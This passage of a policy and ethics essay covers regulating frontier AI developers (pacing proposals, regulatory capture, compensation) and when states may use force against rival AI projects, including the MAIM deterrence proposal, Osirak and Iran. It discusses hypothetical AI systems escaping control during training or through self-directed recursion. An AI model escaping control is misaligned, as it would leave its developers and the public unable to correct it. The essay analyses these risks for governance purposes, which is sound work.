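Both laws provide better notice and appeal than the American export controls. California's is so mild that it needs little justification, though a penalty of $1 million won't worry a company that expects to earn billions from a new model. The European rules can do more to stop a dangerous model, and so depend more on the Commission's judgement. Their threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is also crude. Developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing, so a new model just below the threshold could be more dangerous than an older one above it.

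Rules that a legislature fixes in advance can also become outdated, and lawmakers are slow to act, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If a new model turned out to be able to shut down a power grid, officials couldn't wait two years for a new law. The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Such an order could also expire after a few weeks unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it. Officials could then act in an emergency without gaining a permanent power to decide which companies succeed.

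### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei suggested five principles for a federal law in November 2026. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access employees have. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government would control the pace of progress, for example by blocking models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

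The government would be able to block a model's internal use as well as its public release, but only through a defined process that prevents what Amodei calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That condition is plainly meant to prevent the kind of treatment his company received in June. Lifland (2026) responds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. He still thinks the government should have the power, since the alternative is to let companies weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

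*Regulatory capture* is the use of regulation to serve an industry, or one company within it, instead of the public. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had applied the term to Amodei's plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. There are grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leader benefits if rules make it harder for others to catch up, and an established company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new one.

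Other parts of the plan would hurt the leading company at least as much as its rivals. The company with the best model would lose the most by waiting to use it for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the new rules to override state laws and shield it from lawsuits.

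Anthropic's proposals can be good whatever its motives, just as a drug company can be right that a rival's drug needs more testing. The charge of capture is a better argument about who should write and enforce the rules than about whether the proposals are good. Legislators can take ideas from Amodei, but they shouldn't let Anthropic choose the thresholds or license the people who inspect it.

### Restraining one company or all of them

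Anthropic has begun to apply some of its proposals to itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the second promise absurdly small. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop.

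The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain, as have Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, who used the project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | AI Futures Project's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
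| 14-day wait with each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Longer wait with each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later (60 to 90 days' wait) | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (60 days' wait) |

The two columns measure different milestones, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his estimates for the longer wait are. He also thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Still, a 42-day delay that postpones the danger by 3 days gains only about 7 percent of its length. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay, but they can't start that training run. Waiting periods have a similar limit because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

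Even if a regulator stops all of one developer's work, competition can make the resulting delay shorter than the stop. Suppose Anthropic would develop a dangerous ability in 300 days and a rival would do so in 320. If a regulator stops Anthropic for 42 days, the rival develops the ability first, only 20 days later than Anthropic would have. Stopping both companies would delay it by the full 42 days. If the rival is less careful than Anthropic, restraining Anthropic alone might be worse than doing nothing.

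A restriction is necessary only if it prevents harm. A regulator can justify restraining one company when the danger comes from a particular model, such as one that criminals are about to use in an attack. Withdrawing that model prevents the attack whatever other companies are doing, at least until one of them releases something similar. But if the danger comes from the speed of the whole industry, an order against a single company is hard to justify, because it imposes large costs on that company and may leave everyone else almost as unsafe as before.

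A voluntary delay can still be worthwhile for other reasons. It gives engineers time to fix security problems in the next model, and Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for a longer one. Amodei would add that rivals might follow Anthropic's example. But regulators can't count on that, and the estimates suggest they should aim for rules that cover every leading developer.

Many of the people such rules would affect have asked for something similar. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Its reason is that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In comments published with the statement, one supporter wants these methods to be ready before anyone needs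 them, and another warns that a badly designed slowdown could make things worse.

Like the company leaders who later backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, these employees could hardly object to a limit that also bound their competitors. But their letter isn't quite consent, because they ask for tools without endorsing any particular limit, and they can't agree on behalf of their companies' shareholders or of companies whose staff didn't sign. The letter is better evidence that a shared rule would meet a real need than that everyone has waived the right to object to one.

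Lifland goes much further than the letter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Such a pause would need more justification than a waiting period, because it would also delay medicines and other benefits. Amodei rejects it partly for that reason. Lifland and Amodei agree that companies shouldn't decide entirely for themselves how fast to go.

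### Whether restricted companies deserve compensation

If a regulator closes a project, Nozick's principle usually doesn't require anyone to compensate the company, because a company with other profitable work isn't at a disadvantage in his sense. American courts have reached similar results without relying on Nozick. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court considered a Virginia law that required landowners to cut down red cedars infected with a fungus. The fungus did little harm to the cedars but could ruin nearby apple orchards. The owners had done nothing wrong, yet the court held that the state didn't have to pay them for the lost value of their trees.

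An AI company has a weaker claim to compensation than the owners of the cedars. It chose a risky business, and its investors hope for enormous profits partly because the technology is so powerful. They can also consider the chance of regulation when they buy shares. Paying companies to give up dangerous projects would encourage them to start more. So a company should normally bear the cost of a general rule it could have foreseen, such as a waiting period or mandatory testing.

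A sudden order against one company is different, because the company may have had no chance to prepare and it loses customers to rivals. Suppose the government withdraws a model on good evidence, then learns that the danger was never real. The officials acted properly, but the company lost money for the sake of everyone else's safety, much like a quarantined traveller who turns out to be healthy. The public could reasonably share the company's direct losses without paying for all the profits it hoped to make.

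A company has a much stronger claim to compensation if officials had no good evidence or acted out of spite. Officials have then wronged the company, and compensation would repair some of the damage and discourage them from doing it again. Anthropic might have such a claim for the 19 days in June, but nobody can tell while the government's reasons remain secret. A court would first have to make officials explain them.

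Governments also shouldn't make compensation so generous that officials are afraid to act. If an agency had to pay billions out of its own budget whenever a warning proved false, it might ignore warnings that were probably true. Paying compensation from a separate public fund would avoid this, and a judge would decide afterwards whether the order to stop had been reasonable.

The fund could also help people with less money than the company and less control over its decisions. An engineer who loses her job because of a pause may have had no say in how the model was built. A small business might depend on a model that is withdrawn without warning. Advance notice and a gradual withdrawal would prevent some of these losses. When an emergency leaves no time for either, these people have a stronger claim on the fund than shareholders who knowingly invested in a dangerous technology.

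## When rival states may act

A regulator can order a company in its own country to stop training a model, but it has no authority over a foreign government. If American leaders think a Chinese AI project might kill everyone, or Chinese leaders think this about an American one, they can negotiate, threaten or attack. An attack could start a war between two nuclear powers, so it needs a far stronger justification than taking a product off the market does.

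### A stronger neighbour and a new device

On the usual view, which Nozick discusses in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack it, or that has announced it will attack once its forces are ready. It may not strike merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day.

A neighbour preparing an attack is more likely to carry one out, but Nozick shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose neutral experts put the chance that a growing neighbour will attack within ten years at 20 percent. Now suppose instead that the neighbour's scientists have built a device that has a 20 percent chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing. The neighbour is committed to using it within a week, and the countdown has begun. Nozick thinks the country may attack, or threaten to attack unless the neighbour dismantles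 the device within two days. Only the device justifies force, even though the probability is the same in both cases.

He argues that the cases differ because the neighbour with the device has nothing left to decide, while the growing neighbour would still have to choose to start a war. He proposes that nobody may forbid an act that would cause harm only if the person doing it later made another major decision to do wrong. He makes an exception for an act planned as a prelude to the wrong. He doesn't count soldiers carrying out an order, or a leader merely reaffirming an old decision, as another major decision.

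A rival's AI could resemble either the device or the growing army:

| Danger from a rival's AI | What the rival still has to decide | What Nozick's criterion implies |
|---|---|---|
| It might escape during a training run already under way | Nothing | Others may stop the run if the risk is high enough |
| It might escape if the rival trains it in a data centre now under construction | Whether to start the run | Others may stop the run but not the construction |
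| The rival might use it for conquest | Whether to attack | Others may not stop the project |
| The rival is building it in order to conquer others | Nothing, since it has already decided | Others may stop the project |

An AI that escapes may make choices of its own, but those choices don't help the government that built it argue against being stopped by rival states. Nozick asks whether the people who pose the risk must still decide to do wrong before the catastrophe can happen, and the government doesn't have to.

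The criterion would protect a country that publishes a model that helps anyone make a deadly virus, because the country does no further wrong and terrorists make the fatal decision. Few governments would accept that result. Nozick notices that his principle as stated would also protect someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, and he leaves the problem open.

He also considers the objection that a country that waits may become too weak to defend itself. He thinks others may still have to wait if the country gaining strength has good reasons for what it is doing and hasn't committed itself to doing wrong later. This is reasonable for an ordinary army, since a weaker country can find allies or buy weapons, but much harder to accept if the rival's AI would make resistance permanently impossible. Without a rule like this, though, any country could legitimately attack any rival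 that pulled ahead.

### Who is liable before an attack

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan focuses on what people have already done rather than what they have yet to decide. He describes a patient who will soon be completely paralysed for a time. An old enemy tells her that he will kill her then, and she finds a detailed plan in his diary. The police don't believe her, and only one hospital can keep her alive. McMahan thinks she may kill the enemy now if nothing else would save her, even though he hasn't attacked her yet.

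He contrasts the enemy with a five-year-old boy whose genes make him more than 99 percent likely to become a serial killer. Confining the boy for life might be permissible, but it would wrong him because he has done nothing to make himself liable. Society would therefore owe him as normal and happy a life as it could provide.

Nozick's criterion also separates the enemy from the boy, because the enemy has already made his decision and the boy hasn't. Nozick and McMahan disagree about someone who is still deciding. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan imagines that a man's deliberations about a murder raise his victim's risk of death from almost zero to 10 percent. McMahan thinks this already makes the man liable if killing him now is the only way to remove the risk. On Nozick's view, others would have to wait for the man to decide.

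McMahan admits that the point has no practical use, since nobody can observe another person's intentions directly. A government's intentions are even harder to judge, because many leaders with different aims influence what a state does. He suggests looking through last year's newspapers and counting how many predictions about states came true. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* would distinguish preemptive from preventive attacks by how certain an unjustified violation of rights is, rather than by how soon it will happen. That standard would rarely permit an attack on an AI project, because even people who fear a catastrophe seldom claim to be certain of it.

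A first strike also tends to hit people other than the leaders who made the plans. McMahan argues that soldiers on their bases in peacetime can be liable if their government will soon order them to fight an unjust war, they would obey, and they chose to join the army knowing this could happen. But some would have refused the order or left the army before it came. They aren't liable, so killing them needs a lesser-evil justification.

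The staff of an AI project are in a similar position. If the danger is that their government will use the AI for conquest, they may not know the government's plans and may have sworn no oath to obey. If the danger is that the AI will escape, an engineer who runs the training is more like McMahan's careful driver, who has no further choice to make before the harm occurs. In either case, a strike would also endanger bystanders, as a private attack would.

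McMahan thinks only a nearly apocalyptic danger could justify a preventive war as the lesser evil, because the war's harms are almost certain and the danger is not. Human extinction is bad enough to qualify, but the war's harms still have to be weighed against it. Suppose a strike would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, averting 80 million expected deaths. If it also had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed two billion people, it would cause 100 million expected deaths. With a 1 percent chance of war, it would cause 20 million, and the strike would save lives on average. But if a strike had to avert ten times as much harm as it caused, the chance of war could be no higher than 0.4 percent, and nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war that precisely.

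### What the law allows

The classic legal test comes from a raid in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". States later read this as permission to strike first at an enemy about to attack.

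The United Nations Charter of 1945 is stricter. It bans the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". International lawyers disagree about whether the *Caroline* exception survived. McMahan points out that there is much more agreement among them that preventive war is illegal.

In 2002, President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy claimed a right to act "preemptively" even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. McMahan notes that acting on such uncertain threats is preventive war, not preemption. The United States invaded Iraq the following year over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

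In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Shue (2005) uses an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why a ban on first strikes makes countries safer. When neither of two rivals expects the other to strike first, both do best to wait. If first strikes become acceptable, each has to worry that the other will strike out of fear, and could therefore attack first in self-defence.

Shue makes an exception for terrorists who will attack whatever anyone else does. A runaway AI might be equally unresponsive to restraint, but the government building it does respond to what others do, and may hurry or hide its work if it expects an attack.

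Luban (2016, first published in 2004) rejects a general permission for preventive war but defends a narrower one against rogue states. He requires that the seriousness of the threat come from the target's deliberate acts, since otherwise the doctrine would justify too many wars. It is unclear how this applies to an AI accident, because a government trains a model deliberately but doesn't intend to lose control of it. Nozick's criterion supports using force against this kind of danger, because a catastrophe could follow without any further wrong decision.

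Dipert (2021) uses game-theory simulations to argue against the prediction that permitting preventive war would lead to more wars. The result applies less well to real governments if they misjudge their rivals more often than the simulated ones do. McMahan thinks real governments would misapply a permission for preventive war, because citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just.

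Kissinger argues in *The Rules on Preventive Force* that preventive force doesn't apply to an established nuclear power, because a country that feared losing its weapons might use them first. The best-known attacks on nuclear programmes have targeted countries that didn't yet have the bomb.

### Osirak and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that French engineers were building near Baghdad. Iraq said the reactor was for electricity. McMahan finds that hard to believe of a country with so much oil, and he quotes an official Iraqi newspaper that said the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". Iraq had never signed an armistice with Israel. Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have released radioactive material, so Israel had reason to think it must strike before then or not at all.

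McMahan considers Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor illegal but thinks there is a very strong case that it was legitimate. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, but his verdict relies partly on his belief that nobody was hurt. On Nozick's criterion, the raid was permissible only if Iraq had already decided to use the reactor for an attack on Israel, because otherwise Iraq still had to build a bomb and choose to drop it.

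The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The raid's effects are also disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined effort to build a bomb. Inspectors uncovered that effort only after the 1991 Gulf War.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States joined by bombing three sites. Israel said that Iran was close to having a weapon, although American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran wasn't building one. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Many international lawyers replied that no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. Defenders of the strikes argued that Israel and Iran, which had exchanged missiles in 2024, were already in an armed conflict, so the June attack was not a first strike.

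An early assessment by the American Defense Intelligence Agency found that the bombing had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated the delay at up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 dead. The dead included over a dozen nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel killed in their homes. On McMahan's account, a scientist who knowingly helped to plan an unjust attack could be liable, but the scientist's relatives and neighbours could not.

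Both attacks destroyed buildings but did less to determine what the target would do next. The same could happen with an attack on an AI project, because engineers would still know how to build the system and their government would have a new reason to hide the next attempt.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will not let a rival unilaterally build *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. The rival could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. They conclude that other states will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that the fear of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying.

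They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States could respond in steps, starting with spying and covert disruption and, in the worst case, physically attacking data centres. The three think such attacks would probably be unnecessary. They recommend that governments tell one another what would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

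They reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger one. They also worry about how much risk a government would accept to avoid losing a race. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A government that feared defeat might accept a chance of disaster above 10 percent.

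RAND, an American research organisation, published a critique that called such threats "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is being coercive, and a rival that threatens to sabotage its project is only trying to keep a balance of power. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and expect international norms to change as governments recognise the danger.

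Of their arguments, Nozick's criterion rules out the one from dominance. A state that may become overwhelmingly strong still has to decide to attack, and although others can't trust it, that is true of every growing power. The argument would succeed against a government that had announced a plan to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an American commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence as a bid for a strategic monopoly. But many people who want to be first, including Amodei, say they want to stop someone worse from building it first.

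The danger of losing control gives them a better case. They are most concerned about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement, and they think a full-speed attempt would probably end in a loss of control. If they are right, starting one is much like starting the countdown on Nozick's device, and even an ally could object. Current law would still be against them, because a training run isn't an armed attack, however dangerous it is.

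### Whether the threat would work

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises why he and his RAND colleagues think MAIM would fail. They argue that the threat isn't believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Spies couldn't reliably tell how close the other side was to superintelligence, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Each government would also be close to paranoid about the other.

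An example with invented figures shows how easily this could go wrong. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 suspicious projects are real attempts at superintelligence, and an intelligence service detects 90 percent of them but also raises the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless projects. It would then raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would attack a harmless project about five times out of six.

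Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing for superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. States already spy on each other and prepare to disrupt each other's computers. Governments would be less likely to make a mistake if they agreed on steps and inspections than if each acted without warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. If the warning signs remain unclear, the mildest forms of disruption can serve as a warning.

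That last reply is worrying because the first act of sabotage would warn the other side only if it understood what had happened and who had done it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who was responsible, but a government can't respond to a warning if it doesn't know who sent it, and it might blame the wrong country.

Mazarr also doubts that there will be a moment when one side becomes dominant. He expects AI to improve in many steps, at different speeds in different fields, and to cause a series of separate incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description. He wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, to keep up with each other, and to protect their societies against accidents and misuse. But if progress is very sudden, the promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

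The researcher Oscar Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks MAIM down into three claims about a case in which the United States leads, and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
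2. China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Delaney doubts the first claim mainly because even an early superintelligence might be unable to disable every nuclear weapon, so China might not be defenceless. China might also hope to catch up, or fear retaliation. The American public would probably prefer a deal to a nuclear war, but leaders might think that giving in would look weak.

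Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. The distinction matters because Hendrycks and his co-authors defend both. If China would bomb an American data centre, American leaders should take that into account, but that doesn't make the bombing right. The recommendation also, oddly, gives someone who favours MAIM a reason to keep data centres open to foreign sabotage, even though everyone has a reason to stop criminals from stealing the models inside.

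### A state that is racing too

Both leading AI powers are building the technology that they fear in each other's hands. When Nozick discusses groups competing for dominance, he asks what right anyone has to force others not to behave as he does himself. One possible answer is that a government knows its own intentions better than its rival's, and may be sure that it would use superintelligence only for good. But its rival can say the same, and Nozick wonders whether anyone can be confident about what they would do with that much power.

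A state that is racing to develop AI is therefore hypocritical if it complains merely that its rival is racing, but the complaint can still be true. A drunk driver can truthfully say that another drunk driver is endangering his children. The children are still entitled to protection despite what their father does, and so are the racing state's citizens and people in countries with no large AI projects.

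A racing state's main difficulty is showing that sabotaging its rival is necessary. Suppose two countries' projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of killing everyone, for a total risk of 19 percent. If one country sabotages the other and carries on, the risk falls to 10 percent, but if both stop, it falls to zero. A government that says it is acting to protect humanity should therefore first offer to stop its own project, under inspection, if its rival does the same, and a government that won't make that offer is probably trying to win the race.

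Whether China restrains itself also matters in practice. Delaney expects that Chinese sabotage would be much more likely to provoke the United States if China kept racing. Delaney also expects that if China were worried enough to attempt sabotage, it would probably accept limits on itself too.

A state that is building AI itself could still fairly object to a rival's project if its own were much safer. If its risk were 1 percent and its rival's 10 percent, stopping the rival alone would remove most of the danger. But each side is likely to think it is the careful one. The government that most overestimates the danger from its rival is also the most likely to strike, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

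Countries that have fallen behind in AI may have the strongest complaint, since they bear the risk without a comparable share of the benefits. They may also be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

### Force to uphold a treaty

Yudkowsky also accepts that states may have to use force, but he wants it to uphold an existing agreement. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he imagines that North Korea steals AI chips and builds an unmonitored data centre after the great powers have banned such projects. He thinks those powers should warn North Korea that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He would accept the risk of retaliation with North Korea's roughly 50 nuclear bombs because he thinks it would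 be unlikely to use them and that a runaway superintelligence would be worse.

He wants the threat to be blunt. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as a sign that it wouldn't fight. A similar misunderstanding may have encouraged Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990.

Enforcing a treaty ban by force avoids several objections to MAIM. The countries enforcing the ban would also obey it, so they wouldn't be hypocrites. Inspectors would reduce false alarms. Everyone would know in advance what was forbidden, and a government that went ahead after a clear warning could hardly claim to be blameless. Its data centre might not be dangerous by itself, but leaving it standing might lead other countries to abandon the ban.

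But North Korea never agreed to any of this, and a treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it. The Security Council could make the ban binding on everyone and authorise force to uphold it. The United States and China can each veto such a decision, so both would have to agree, as they would for the treaty itself. Lango discusses a related proposal by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane for a new international institution to govern preventive force. Either arrangement would give the decision to someone other than the state that feels threatened.

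Excluded countries would also be owed something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A ban on dangerous AI could similarly guarantee every country access to safe systems and the medicines discovered with their help. This would resemble the compensation Nozick thinks a community owes people it stops from taking risks, and it would give North Korea less reason to build its own data centre.

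Hendrycks and Khoja think threats could lead to such an agreement, because rivals that can sabotage each other have a reason to accept inspections. Yudkowsky points to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other, because neither wanted a nuclear war. Starting with that shared interest would be safer than starting with sabotage, if the two governments are willing to talk.

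### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American government had announced regular discussions with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned it.

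Although none of this yet limits what either country may build, it gives the two governments a less harmful way to reduce the danger, which makes a preventive attack harder to justify. If one side used the talks only to gain time, the other would have a stronger case for milder pressure, such as trade restrictions, well before it had a case for bombing.

The channel for incidents may be the most useful result so far. A government that detected an alarming training run could use it to ask about the run before deciding what to do. The other government could then open the site to inspectors, or stop the run while the two sides worked out what was happening. The channel can't show that a project is safe.
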